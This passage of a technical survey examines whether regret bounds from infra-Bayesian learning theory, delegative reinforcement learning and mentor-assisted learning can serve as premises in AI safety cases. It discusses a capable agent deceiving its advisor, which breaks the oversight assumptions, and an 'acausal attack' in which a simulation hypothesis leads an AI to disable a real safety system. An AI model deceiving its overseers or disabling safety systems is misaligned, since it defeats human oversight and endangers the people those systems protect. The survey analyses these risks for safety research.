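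Theorem 1 is the main result. For every model M in the class, with ε = √(β/T),

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathrm{E2D}, M, T) \le 2T \cdot \mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}) + \alpha + 2T\delta$$

The proof splits each round's regret into the shortfall and the optimism of the prediction. The optimism adds up to at most α. If the true model lies within ε² of the prediction, its shortfall on that round is at most the DEC. If it lies k times as far away, it can carry a weight of 1/k, so its shortfall is at most k times the DEC. The total distance is at most β, which equals Tε², so these multiples add up to at most T and the shortfalls add up to at most 2T times the DEC. Each of the two bounds on the estimator can fail with probability δ, and a failure adds at most T to the regret, so the regret bound includes another 2Tδ.

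### A prediction market as the estimator

Theorem 1 needs an estimator for which β and α are small. Appel and Kosoy use the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE), which works like a prediction market. The "bettors" are entries in a table, each with a share of a fixed amount of wealth. Each model in the class has one bettor. There is also a "pessimist", which bets that rewards will be lower than predicted, and a bettor with a uniform distribution, which prevents division by zero. The pessimist starts with about half of the wealth, and the models share the other half equally.

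On each round RUE sets the market's odds, which are also its prediction, so that the total wealth will stay the same whatever the agent observes. After observation o, it multiplies the wealth of the bettor for model M by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu_M(o)}{\hat{M}(o)}} + D_H^2(\hat{M} \to M)$$

where M̂ is the market's distribution for the chosen action and μ_M is the closest distribution to it that M allows. If the market's odds are right, this factor averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair. If M is true and the market disagrees with it, the bettor tends to profit.

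But no bettor can end up with more than all the wealth. The bettor for a true model starts with a share of 1/(2|H|), where |H| is the number of models, so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most 2|H|. Each round on which the market strays from the true model uses up some of that room, which limits the total distance. The same reasoning applies to the pessimist and limits the total optimism. Theorem 2 gives the resulting bounds:

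$$\beta \le \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad \alpha \le \sqrt{T}\left(2\sqrt{\ln 2} + \sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

For a million models, a million rounds and a δ of one in a million, β is about 28 and α is about 6,900. Multiplying the number of models by a million would add only 14 to β. If the fuzzy DEC were equal to ε, the full regret bound would be about 17,600, or 0.018 per round.

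RUE needs a finite class of models. For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy pick a finite number of models such that every model in the class is close to one of them. They enlarge each of these to include all distributions within a small distance. If the class contains a true model, at least one of the enlarged models is true, although it is less informative. This would not work with exact models, because an exact model that is only close to the truth is false.

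### Which classes an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm's worst regret over the class grows no faster than T^q, for some q below 1. The average regret per round then falls to zero in the long run. Corollary 1 shows that E2D learns the class if the fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and an estimator exists for which β and α grow more slowly than T. The table shows how the rate depends on the power of ε, ignoring constants, logarithms and the difficulty of estimation.

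| Fuzzy DEC shrinks like | E2D's regret grows at most like | Any algorithm's worst regret grows at least like | Rounds until E2D's bound averages 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | the theorem gives no bound | 10 thousand |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | 100 million |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | 1 trillion |

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is much wider than the one Foster and colleagues found for ordinary models, but the bounds agree on which classes are not learnable. By Corollary 2, if the fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, as 1/ln(1/ε) does, then every algorithm's worst regret eventually exceeds T^q for every q below 1. So if a good enough estimator exists, the fuzzy DEC determines whether a class is learnable. But the definition of learnable ignores constants, so a class that needs a trillion rounds still qualifies.

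### Imprecise linear bandits

Appel and Kosoy first apply the theorem to the bandits from the 2024 thesis. In these bandits, each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional space and imposes W linear equations on the outcome probabilities. Nature can choose any probabilities that satisfy the equations.

In one of the thesis's examples, a doctor sets a patient's doses of several drugs each month, and the patient may have any combination of three symptoms, A, B and C. The chance of symptom A depends on the doses in a known way, apart from one number that differs between patients. The chance of symptom C depends on the doses, on which of the other two symptoms are present, and on four more numbers specific to the patient. Symptom B is poorly understood and may depend on the patient's whole history, so the model makes no assumption about how it arises. A hypothesis therefore consists of the five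 numbers for symptoms A and C.

Kosoy proved a regret bound for these bandits of order

$$Z^2\left(\frac{1}{s}+1\right)R\sqrt{WT}$$

and the 2025 paper replaces Z² with Z. The other two parameters have no counterpart in ordinary linear bandits. R measures how unevenly the equations stretch different directions. The number s is the sine of an angle between a model's set and the boundary of the space of all probability distributions, and the bound becomes large when that angle is small.

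With ten dimensions, the change makes the bound ten times smaller, so the number of rounds needed for a given average regret falls by a factor of 100. The new bound is linear in the dimension, which is the best any algorithm can achieve for ordinary linear bandits. Neither bound depends on the number of actions, because an observation after one action is also evidence about the others.

The patient example also shows how far the bound is from practical use. Monthly appointments for 30 years provide only 360 rounds. The most anyone could lose in that time is 360, and any bound of the form c√T exceeds this once c is above 19. The limit Appel and Kosoy prove on the fuzzy DEC in this setting includes a factor of 16(1/s + 1), which is at least 32. Constants in such proofs are often loose, so the algorithm may do much better than its bound.

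### Reinforcement learning in small finite worlds

The household robot needs more than a bandit model, because what it does now affects what it can do next. A Markov decision process describes such a world as a set of states, where taking an action in a state leads to a reward and a next state with fixed probabilities. A robust Markov decision process replaces each of these probability distributions with a set of distributions, from which nature chooses. It is mathematically the same as a game in which nature tries to minimise the agent's reward.

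Appel and Kosoy consider worlds with S states and A actions that restart after H steps. They treat each episode as a single decision, where the agent's "action" is a policy for the episode and its "observation" is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards. They also assume that nature has some permitted way to behave that keeps the expected future reward in the episode at 1 or less, whatever the agent does. The maximin value of an episode therefore lies between 0 and 1.

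The class of all such worlds is too large to estimate directly, because it has infinitely many dimensions. But for each state and step, the agent needs to know only one good action and a lower bound on its expected reward plus the guaranteed value of the next state. A model that consists only of these lower bounds is true whenever the full model is true, and it has the same maximin value. An algorithm with low regret on the simpler model therefore has low regret on the full one.

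For these worlds, Theorem 4 limits a slightly modified fuzzy DEC, in which the distance adds up the prediction errors at each step of the episode:

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon \le 2\sqrt{2(HSA+1)}\;\varepsilon$$

The proof puts a price γ on information. It shows that the shortfall minus γ times the distance is at most 2(HSA+1)/γ, so the DEC is at most 2(HSA+1)/γ + γε². Choosing the γ that makes this sum smallest gives the result. A custom version of the prediction market has a β of order HS², ignoring logarithms. With ε = √(β/T), Theorem 1 then gives a regret of order

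$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$$

over T episodes. The average regret per episode is this divided by T, so it falls below 0.01 after about 10,000 × H²S³A episodes. A world with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps needs about 4 billion. A simulator that ran a million episodes a second would get through them in just over an hour.

That figure leaves out constants and logarithms. Including them, with the values from the proofs, raises it to about 70 trillion episodes, which would take a little over two years at the same speed.

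The number of states is a bigger problem. A world described by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether each of 20 doors is open, has about a million states. Even without the constants, the bound then needs about 5×10²⁴ episodes, which would take roughly 150 billion years at a million episodes per second. A robot in a real kitchen would encounter far more than 20 relevant features.

The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). It grows faster than the new bound with the number of episodes, but more slowly with the number of states. On the same reward scale, the new bound is lower only after about S⁷A episodes. In the ten-state world that is 40 million, so the new bound is better at the episode counts that matter. In the million-state world, the older bound would reach an average of 0.01 after about 4×10¹⁵ episodes, roughly a billion times fewer than the new one.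 Even so, running them would take more than a century at a million episodes a second.

### Why a short description does not guarantee fast learning

A list of 20 features is short, and so are many of the rules that might govern them. But the password game shows that restricting an agent to worlds with short descriptions isn't enough to make it learn much faster than the number of states suggests.

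Now suppose the agent has one short, exact model for each code, and entering a whole code counts as one action. Suppose also that the estimator predicts that no code will work. However the agent spreads its probability over the codes, at least one code has a probability of no more than one in 1.1 trillion. That code's model differs from the prediction only if the agent enters the code, so the two are almost identical, yet the model's shortfall is 1, the largest possible. The fuzzy DEC therefore stays at 1 until ε² is smaller than one in 1.1 trillion.

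With a δ of 0.001, RUE's inaccuracy bound for this class is about 35, because "nothing will happen" is nearly always a correct prediction. But ε² equals β/T, so Theorem 1 cannot give a useful bound before about 39 trillion tries. A short description keeps β small but not the DEC, because the agent can predict almost perfectly and still not know which code works. The class still counts as learnable, since an algorithm can try every code once and then repeat the one that worked, so that its regret never exceeds 1.1 trillion however long it runs.

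A similar effect appears in a simpler problem without actions. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that predicts a set of possible labels, such as the symbols that could come next in a computer program. The learner makes a mistake if the real label is outside its set, or if the set includes a label that the true hypothesis forbids. Depending on the hypothesis class, the number of mistakes over N rounds stays bounded, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N.

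In one of the paper's examples, each of n hypotheses allows either of two labels everywhere except at one place, where it allows only one. A learner facing 1,000 such hypotheses may have to make 999 mistakes, because each mistake rules out only one hypothesis. In ordinary online learning, where every hypothesis gives a single label, a learner never needs to make more than 9 mistakes on a class of that size. All these results assume that one of the hypotheses is true, and they count mistakes instead of reward, so they do not directly support a claim about an agent's behaviour.

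An agent can learn quickly only if each observation gives it information about many hypotheses in its class at once. This is true in linear bandits but not in the password game. A safety case would therefore have to show that the models relevant to a real system have similar structure.

### The bound as a safety premise

The table marks the 2025 bound against the seven conditions from the previous section.

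| Condition | How the 2025 bound fares |
|---|---|
| The system runs the algorithm | The bound covers only E2D with a suitable estimator, or a proven approximation. This applies to the 2026 implementation as well |
| The world fits the class | Much easier to meet than with exact models, but one model still has to hold after every history |
| The benchmark is safe | Depends on the models. A vague model can have a very low maximin value |
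| The reward is what people want | Assumed. The reward is a known function of the agent's actions and observations |
| No irreversible harm | Not met |
| The bound is small | Only in tiny worlds, or for classes with helpful structure |
| The algorithm is feasible | Not met |

Appel and Kosoy state that their reinforcement learning algorithm is not computationally efficient. Each prediction requires only convex optimisation, which computers normally do well, but the market has far too many bettors, one for every way of assigning finely spaced values to the possible next states. The spacing used in the proof gives about 10⁷⁸ bettors for the ten-state world and a run of 4 billion episodes.

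As of June 2025, nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret that grows like √T in these worlds. Qiaomin Xie and colleagues have such an algorithm for a closely related game, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's moves. The household robot sees what people do but not which probability distribution their behaviour came from.

Theorem 1 does not exclude traps, so it is easy to miss that its bound does not guard against irreversible harm. Suppose pressing one button wrecks a plant, and every action earns 0 from then on. A model is true only if it holds after every history, including those where the agent has already pressed the button. Every true model must therefore allow a reward of 0 for every action, so its maximin value is 0. The theorem still holds, but an agent that wrecks the plant on the first round has no regret.

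Restarting the world after each episode helps only with damage that the restart undoes. A robot that knocks over a glass in a simulated kitchen loses at most the rest of that episode's reward, but if it burns down a real kitchen, the damage remains when the next episode begins.

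## Regret bounds when some mistakes cannot be undone

A robot that burns down a kitchen has fallen into a trap, because nothing it does afterwards can make up for the loss. If traps are possible and an agent can learn only from its own experience, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. The theorems that avoid this problem assume the agent can ask a person for help, so their value as safety premises depends on what else they assume about that person.

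### Why experience alone is not enough

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, the agent earns 1 per round as long as it presses button A, but once it presses button B, it earns 0 forever. In the other, the buttons are swapped. The agent has seen nothing before its first press, so the probability p that it presses A first is the same in both worlds. Over T rounds, its expected regret is at least (1 − p)T in the world where B is the trap and at least pT in the world where A is the trap. These two bounds add up to T, so every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of the two worlds.

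Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 a round until it pulls a lever, which fixes its reward forever at 1 in a good world and at 0 in a bad one. The two worlds look the same until the agent pulls the lever, so it cannot base its decision on which world it is in. Each round of waiting adds 0.5 to its regret in the good world, and each round from the pull onwards adds 0.5 in the bad one. Over T rounds, the two regrets add up to T/2, so one of them is at least T/4. Caution does not solve the problem, because an agent that never pulls the lever is safe but has the largest possible regret in the good world.

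An imprecise model can avoid this result only by lowering the benchmark, as with the wrecked plant in the previous section. If a single model of the whole run allows both button worlds, an agent that chooses its first press by coin toss has no regret, despite a 50% chance of permanent ruin. If the hypothesis class instead contains the two worlds as separate models, the original proof still applies.

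### How the usual theorems leave traps out

Most theorems about reinforcement learning assume there are no traps. Some assume that the world resets after each episode. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and their bounds grow with the world's "diameter". This is the average number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are farthest apart. For example, a well-known regret bound by Thomas Jaksch and colleagues is of order DS√(AT) after T steps in a world with diameter D, S states and A actions.

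A safety case that cites such a theorem has to include among its premises the assumption that the system can recover from any mistake it makes. That may well be true of software in a simulator, but for a surgical robot it is close to what the safety case was supposed to establish. Damage that can be repaired, but only slowly, also weakens the bound. Suppose an agent makes one decision a minute and could wreck a plant that takes ten years to rebuild. The diameter is then about 5.3 million. With 10 states and 4 actions, Jaksch's bound exceeds the total reward available for the first 21 billion years, even without its constants.

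Another approach compares the agent with the best policy from whatever state it has already reached. Kosoy points out that an agent can then enter a trap and still have low regret, because from then on it is compared only with policies that also start in the trap. Algorithms that achieve low regret of this kind in a wide enough class of worlds eventually enter every trap they come across, since they keep trying everything. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a similar result for agents guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable world. Under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1. A strong guarantee about learning can therefore be a reason to doubt an agent's safety, because the agent has to explore so much to meet it.

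### An advisor who can take over

An agent can avoid traps only if it knows something about them in advance. People have this knowledge for any task they can do themselves, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as mathematics. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent learns this knowledge by watching an advisor. On each round, the agent either acts or lets the advisor choose the action. The advisor's action affects the world just as the agent's would, and the agent sees it.

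The theorem makes two assumptions about the advisor, which must hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run.
- The advisor has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor's behaviour. One of them must be true. The agent then works as follows:

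1. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis agrees that the advisor might take that action in this state. If any hypothesis implies that the advisor never would, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs on what it sees, and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

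The agent thus treats an action as safe if it is confident that the advisor might take it. It delegates when its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so the advisor's choice helps it tell which hypothesis is true. The proof shows that the agent has little left to learn this way after on the order of ln N/(ηε) delegations. The agent has to drop hypotheses because otherwise one far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate forever. But it may drop the true hypothesis by mistake, with probability less than ηN, and could then walk into a trap.

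Kosoy's theorem gives less weight to later rewards, which creates an effective horizon of H rounds. With the best choice of η, the average regret per round is at most

$$C\left(\frac{N^6 \ln N \,\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+A\right)(\tau+1)}{H}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here A is the number of actions, τ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a constant the paper does not specify. Total regret therefore grows like H^(3/4), while the number of delegations grows only like H^(1/4), except for a small chance that there are many more.

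The bound is large even for tiny problems. With ten actions, two hypotheses, an ε of 0.1, a τ of 9 and an assumed C of 1, the bound on average regret reaches 0.01 at a horizon of about 890 billion rounds. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon is about 9×10²² rounds, or roughly 3 billion years at a million rounds a second. The hypotheses are exact models, so the theorem requires the realizability assumption that infra-Bayesianism was meant to remove. The 2025 bound drops that assumption, but its agent has no advisor.

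The advisor does not have to be good at the task. In a bandit where every arm is safe, an advisor who picks arms at random meets both conditions, and the agent still learns which arm is best. In a task with 20 steps, an advisor who gets each step right a tenth of the time would complete the whole task about once in 10²⁰ attempts, but the agent can learn to complete it reliably.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

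Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the list of world models. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation, and otherwise gets no feedback. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that round, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's, on the same sequence of situations.

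The agent needs to apply the mentor's answers in other situations, so Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the mentor's action in one situation is used in another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

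They first prove that this is not enough. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the agent has two actions. Divide the line into 30,000 sections and toss a coin to decide which action is safe in each. The other action carries a risk of catastrophe, about 1 in 120,000 on average if L is 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in the rest. About half of its guesses are wrong, and the small risks add up until it has about a 2 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it. In general, if the share of rounds on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the maximum.

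The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The algorithm keeps a running guess at this policy and asks the mentor for help at random times to improve it. Before it acts on the guess, it looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the same action, and it asks the mentor if it finds none.

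This limits both the number of mistakes and the harm from each one. In the 2025 version, with situations on a line, L = 1 and a run of 100 million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. It acts alone only within 0.0001 of a situation where the mentor took the same action, so each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, and all of them together add at most about 1 percent. The agent asks the mentor roughly a million questions, or one every 100 rounds.

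This guarantee limits the total added risk over a run, and the limit falls towards zero as runs get longer. The safety cases considered earlier needed this kind of limit, which no agent learning alone could provide even across all two-armed bandits.

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with traps while asking its mentor for help less and less often. The sequel by Plaut and colleagues proves that it can, using an algorithm of the same kind. They compare separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so an agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven has a regret of nearly T. The agent never observes its rewards, so its behaviour can't depend on how anyone measures damage. The guarantee therefore holds for every measure of damage that satisfies local generalization, including measures of how far the agent has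 drifted from states the mentor would reach. They use this to show that the agent's regret in reward is at most (T + 1) times its total added risk. In the example, that bound is about a million over 100 million rounds, or 0.01 per round.

When n numbers describe each situation, both the regret and the number of questions grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The table shows how many rounds it takes for each quantity to fall to 1 percent, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

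| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Added risk of catastrophe (2024) | Share of rounds with a question (2024) | Added risk, share of questions and average regret (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹² |
| 10 | 10⁴² | 10⁸⁴ | 10⁴⁴ |

Covering a space with many dimensions takes so many questions that even ten numbers per situation is impractical, and a camera image contains millions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent examples at the start could improve the bounds considerably. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because one step takes too much computation and the algorithm must measure perfectly how similar two situations are. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut notes that researchers have widely studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs for image classification, but less for agents.

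### When the agent is more capable than its advisor

The two approaches ask different things of the human.

| | Delegative reinforcement learning | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Does the human have to avoid traps? | Yes, in every state | No, but the agent is only guaranteed to be about as safe as the human |
| Does the human have to know the best action? | Only well enough to take it with probability above ε | No |
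| What does the agent's reward approach? | The best possible | The human's |
| What has to include the truth? | A finite list of models of the world and the advisor | A known class of policies for the human |

Kosoy's first assumption is hard to defend for an agent that can do things its advisor cannot, because the advisor has to be safe in every state, including those that only the agent could have brought about. If software makes thousands of adjustments a minute to a power grid, engineers who have never caused a blackout may still not know what is safe in the configuration it hands over to them. This is less of a problem for Plaut's theorems, because in their proof the agent stays close to the situations the mentor would have reached. But for the same reason, they cover only an agent that does roughly what its mentor would do.

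The assumption about ε has a similar problem. Suppose each action is to submit a complete reactor design, and an engineer has a one in a trillion chance of producing the best one. The horizon needed for the same bound is then about 50 billion times longer than with the ε of 0.1 in the earlier example. Splitting the work into small steps makes ε larger, since an engineer might well choose the right next component. A half-finished design is also harmless, so the danger comes at the last step, when somebody approves the design. The advisor must never approve a design that would cause a disaster, so they must be able to check it, even if they could not have produced it.

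A capable agent might also mislead its advisor. Kosoy's theorem assumes that the advisor's behaviour depends only on the current state, so that state has to include the advisor's beliefs. If deceiving the advisor would cause an irreversible loss, a sound advisor would never take the actions that lead to it, and the agent would learn to avoid them too. But if the advisor has already been deceived and could still prevent the loss by choosing well, it may choose badly. The assumption that the advisor is sound then fails, and the theorem no longer applies.

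Both approaches are harder to apply at greater speed and scale. A person would need about eight years of full-time work to answer a million questions at one minute each, and the theorems assume that the environment doesn't change while the agent waits for each answer. Local generalization is also doubtful for a powerful agent, since changing one character can turn a computer command that deletes a single folder into one that deletes everything. A more suitable measure of similarity would place these commands far apart, but the agent would need that measure before it encountered them.

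These assumptions are most plausible where a competent person already does the same job and the work is slow enough to leave time for questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. That would exclude many of the uses for which people want an AI system more capable than themselves.

### Doing without an advisor

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of the research programme, describes two other approaches to traps. Both were then research directions, and the overview gives no regret bound for either.

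One proposal is the "expanding safety envelope". The agent starts with at least one action that it knows to be safe in every state it can reach by taking such actions. By exploring these actions, it may learn enough to show that others are safe, and exploring those may reveal more. An agent testing a boiler, for example, might start at a low pressure known to be safe. If its models link the readings there to the boiler's strength, it could work out that a slightly higher pressure is also safe, and continue from there. The proposed benchmark is the best policy that uses only actions whose safety the agent can discover this way.

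Kosoy's guiding idea is to be optimistic about uncertainty that the agent can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty that it can resolve only at a large loss. UCB, by contrast, gives a bonus to every action it has seldom tried. In the lever example, leaving the lever alone provides no information about what the lever does, so the lever never enters the envelope. The benchmark then falls to 0.5 a round, and the agent has no regret for leaving the lever alone, even in the good world.

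The main difficulty is that rich hypothesis classes nearly always include a model in which a new action is disastrous, so the agent can show only that the action is probably safe. Kosoy expects that if the agent sometimes takes such risks, guaranteeing any kind of optimal behaviour will probably take too much computation. The overview suggests aiming for a weaker guarantee, which would apply once the agent's beliefs are close to a set of models in which it can discover safe actions step by step.

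The other approach, "metacognitive agents", starts from the fact that an agent can still choose the best policy given its current beliefs even when it cannot guarantee low regret. Finding that policy is NP-hard when there are traps, even approximately and for a small number of simple worlds. Kosoy proposes an agent that can also run programs of its choice and see their outputs. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent could safely learn about computation by trial and error. It could then use what it learned to plan better in the outside world, where trial and error is dangerous.

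The overview lists possible starting points, including existing methods for learning how an unknown machine works by asking questions about it. Kosoy has also sketched a simplified model of how such an agent would handle traps. But even with a perfect solution to the planning problem, the agent would depend on its initial beliefs. If it gave the good lever world a 90 percent probability, it would expect 0.9 a round from pulling the lever and 0.5 from leaving it alone. It would pull the lever and accept what it believed to be a 10 percent chance of permanent ruin. If its beliefs were wrong, the real chance could be much higher.

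## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and its missing regret bound

An agent that cannot learn safely by trial and error depends heavily on its initial beliefs. The usual approach is to give simple hypotheses more weight, but this works badly for an agent that describes the world only in terms of its own inputs and outputs. Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021 as a theory of agents that instead treat themselves as computations run by the physical universe. The theory has a precise mathematical core but no regret bound.

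### Bridge rules

An agent is "Cartesian" if its model of the world has a fixed boundary between agent and environment, crossed only by actions and observations. All the agents in the previous sections are Cartesian. Their hypotheses have to predict observations, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. The laws of physics alone cannot do this, because they describe particles and fields and do not single out any camera. A Cartesian agent therefore has to add "bridge rules", which locate it in the universe and translate between particles and pixels. In Filan's 2022 interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes these rules as far more complicated than the elegant laws they supplement.

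The usual way to favour simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit in its description. A Cartesian agent that does this takes some strange hypotheses seriously. For example, it might consider that ordinary physics holds until every pixel of its camera goes black, and that electromagnetism then becomes twice as strong. A physicist would dismiss this, because describing that event in terms of particles would take a very long exception to the laws of physics. For the agent, however, "every pixel is black" is a short condition. If the exception adds 30 bits, the agent initially considers the hypothesis about a billionth as likely as ordinary physics. Nothing it sees while the camera is uncovered will change that ratio, so it might worry about what will happen if somebody covers the camera.

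Cartesian agents also have trouble reasoning about where they came from. The theory of evolution gains support from explaining why people exist, and it helps them predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot count that existence as evidence for any theory.

### Simulation hypotheses as an attack

Bridge rules may also leave an agent open to manipulation. Suppose an AI considers the hypothesis that it is inside a simulation run by a powerful agent in another universe. The simulator can feed the AI its inputs in a way that needs only a very short bridge rule. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true one, the AI initially considers it about 10³⁰ times as likely. Observations do not correct this, because the simulation matches the real world exactly.

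At a chosen moment, the simulation departs from reality. For instance, it might reward the AI for disabling a safety system. The real AI is almost certain that it is in the simulation, so it disables the real safety system. Kosoy calls this an "acausal attack" because the two universes have no physical contact. The attack can work even if the other universe doesn't exist, as long as the AI believes that something like it might.

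The attack works only if the AI can predict in some detail what the simulator would want, so a system with only a modest understanding of simulators' goals is probably safe from it. A more capable system faces the trap problem again, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until it makes an irreversible choice.

The main advantage of physicalism is that the true hypothesis no longer needs a long bridge rule, so false ones should not start out overwhelmingly more likely. This does not remove the threat completely. Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent could then protect itself by acting only when its leading hypotheses agree, but they have not proved that this works.

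### A joint belief about computations and physics

A physicalist hypothesis describes two things together: what programs output and what happens in the physical world.

The set Γ (gamma) contains the possible "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. With ten programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has 1,024 members. The agent is uncertain which member is correct because it has not run all the programs. Programs that never finish also get an output, which is harmless because nothing in the physical world could contradict it.

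The set Φ (phi) contains the possible physical universes, each with its whole history. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one hypothesis may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

A hypothesis Θ (theta) is a convex set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical one. Because Θ is a set, it can leave a program's output completely open while still describing how that output would affect the world. For example, if a computer runs a program and displays the result, Θ can allow any probability that the output is 0 but require the screen to show 0 whenever the output is 0. Θ also includes distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing probability counts as zero loss.

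### The bridge transform

The bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs under a given hypothesis. The universe counts as running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

The transform adds a third item, α, to each pair. This is the set of computational universes that the physical facts cannot tell apart. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. A distribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transform of Θ if it passes two tests:

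1. The computational universe y is always a member of α.
2. Take any function s that replaces each y with a computational universe s(y). Apply it to the distribution, discard the cases in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. Θ must allow the distribution that remains.

Suppose there is only one program, P, which outputs 0 or 1, and the hypothesis requires a screen to show P's output. Then α cannot contain both outputs, because the hypothesis forbids an output of 1 when the screen shows 0. The universe therefore definitely runs P. If the screen stays blank whatever P outputs, α can contain both, and the universe might not run P.

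There are also cases in between. Let φ₀ and φ₁ be the distributions over physical states when P outputs 0 and 1. If the hypothesis says nothing about which output is right, the highest probability it allows for P not running is

$$1 - d_{TV}(\phi_0, \phi_1)$$

where d_TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If a faulty screen shows the right output 90 percent of the time, the distance is 0.8, so P fails to run with a probability of at most 0.2. This is the same as a screen that shows the true output 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks a digit at random.

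The physical world can contain a fact about two programs without running either. Suppose a lamp lights exactly when P and Q have the same output. If the lamp is on, α can contain both the universe where P and Q output 0 and the one where they output 1. The physical world then determines that the outputs match, but not what they are.

The conditions for a program not to run are strict. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. For the universe not to run this calculation, nobody could ever work it out on a calculator or in their head, and nobody could arrange 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

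The agent uses the same method to find itself. It knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. Suppose that, on seeing a red room, the program could return either "raise the left hand" or "raise the right hand". If a hypothesis implies that the physical world would differ depending on which action the program returns, then that hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The source code therefore serves as a bridge rule, and the agent doesn't need a separate description of its camera.

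This method does not count copies. Kosoy defends this omission in the interview with Filan by pointing out that it is unclear what a copy is. Two servers running the same AI in different rooms might seem to be running two copies, but it is harder to say the same of one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors.

### Why ordinary probabilities do not work

The bridge transform needs imprecise models. If the agent in the blank screen example instead has a single distribution, with a 50 percent chance that P outputs 0, the obvious conclusion that P is not running fails the second test. If P is not running, α contains both outputs, and the test allows s to change every output to 0. Output 0 then has a probability of 100 percent, but the agent's distribution gives it only 50 percent. The only complete distribution that passes is one in which P definitely runs. In general, an agent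 with ordinary probabilities concludes that the universe runs more or less every program.

Its decisions also go wrong. To evaluate an action, a physicalist agent keeps only the part of its belief in which its source code outputs that action, and the discarded probability counts as zero loss. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that it will raise its left hand, and the loss is 0.5 whichever hand it raises. The expected loss is then 0.45 for the left hand and 0.05 for the right, so the agent would raise its right hand only because it thought this unlikely. An imprecise model avoids the problem by allowing each action a probability of up to 1, which makes both expected losses 0.5.

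An agent could also avoid the second problem by rescaling the probabilities, but it cannot do this for an action it is certain not to take, and rescaling would not fix the bridge transform.

### Choosing a policy

The agent's loss L is a function of the programs' outputs and of which programs the universe runs. For a single hypothesis, the loss of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\pi) = \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[L(y,\alpha)\right]$$

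where the maximum is over all distributions θ in the bridge transform of the hypothesis that are consistent with the agent following π. This is the worst-case rule from earlier sections, with losses instead of rewards.

Because the loss does not depend directly on observations, it can include suffering that the agent never sees. An agent with such a loss function would gain nothing by covering its camera, which helps a safety case. But the loss also can't depend on what a program runs on, so an agent that values trees is equally satisfied by a sufficiently accurate simulation of them. Kosoy accepts this consequence, but people who care whether the trees are physical might not.

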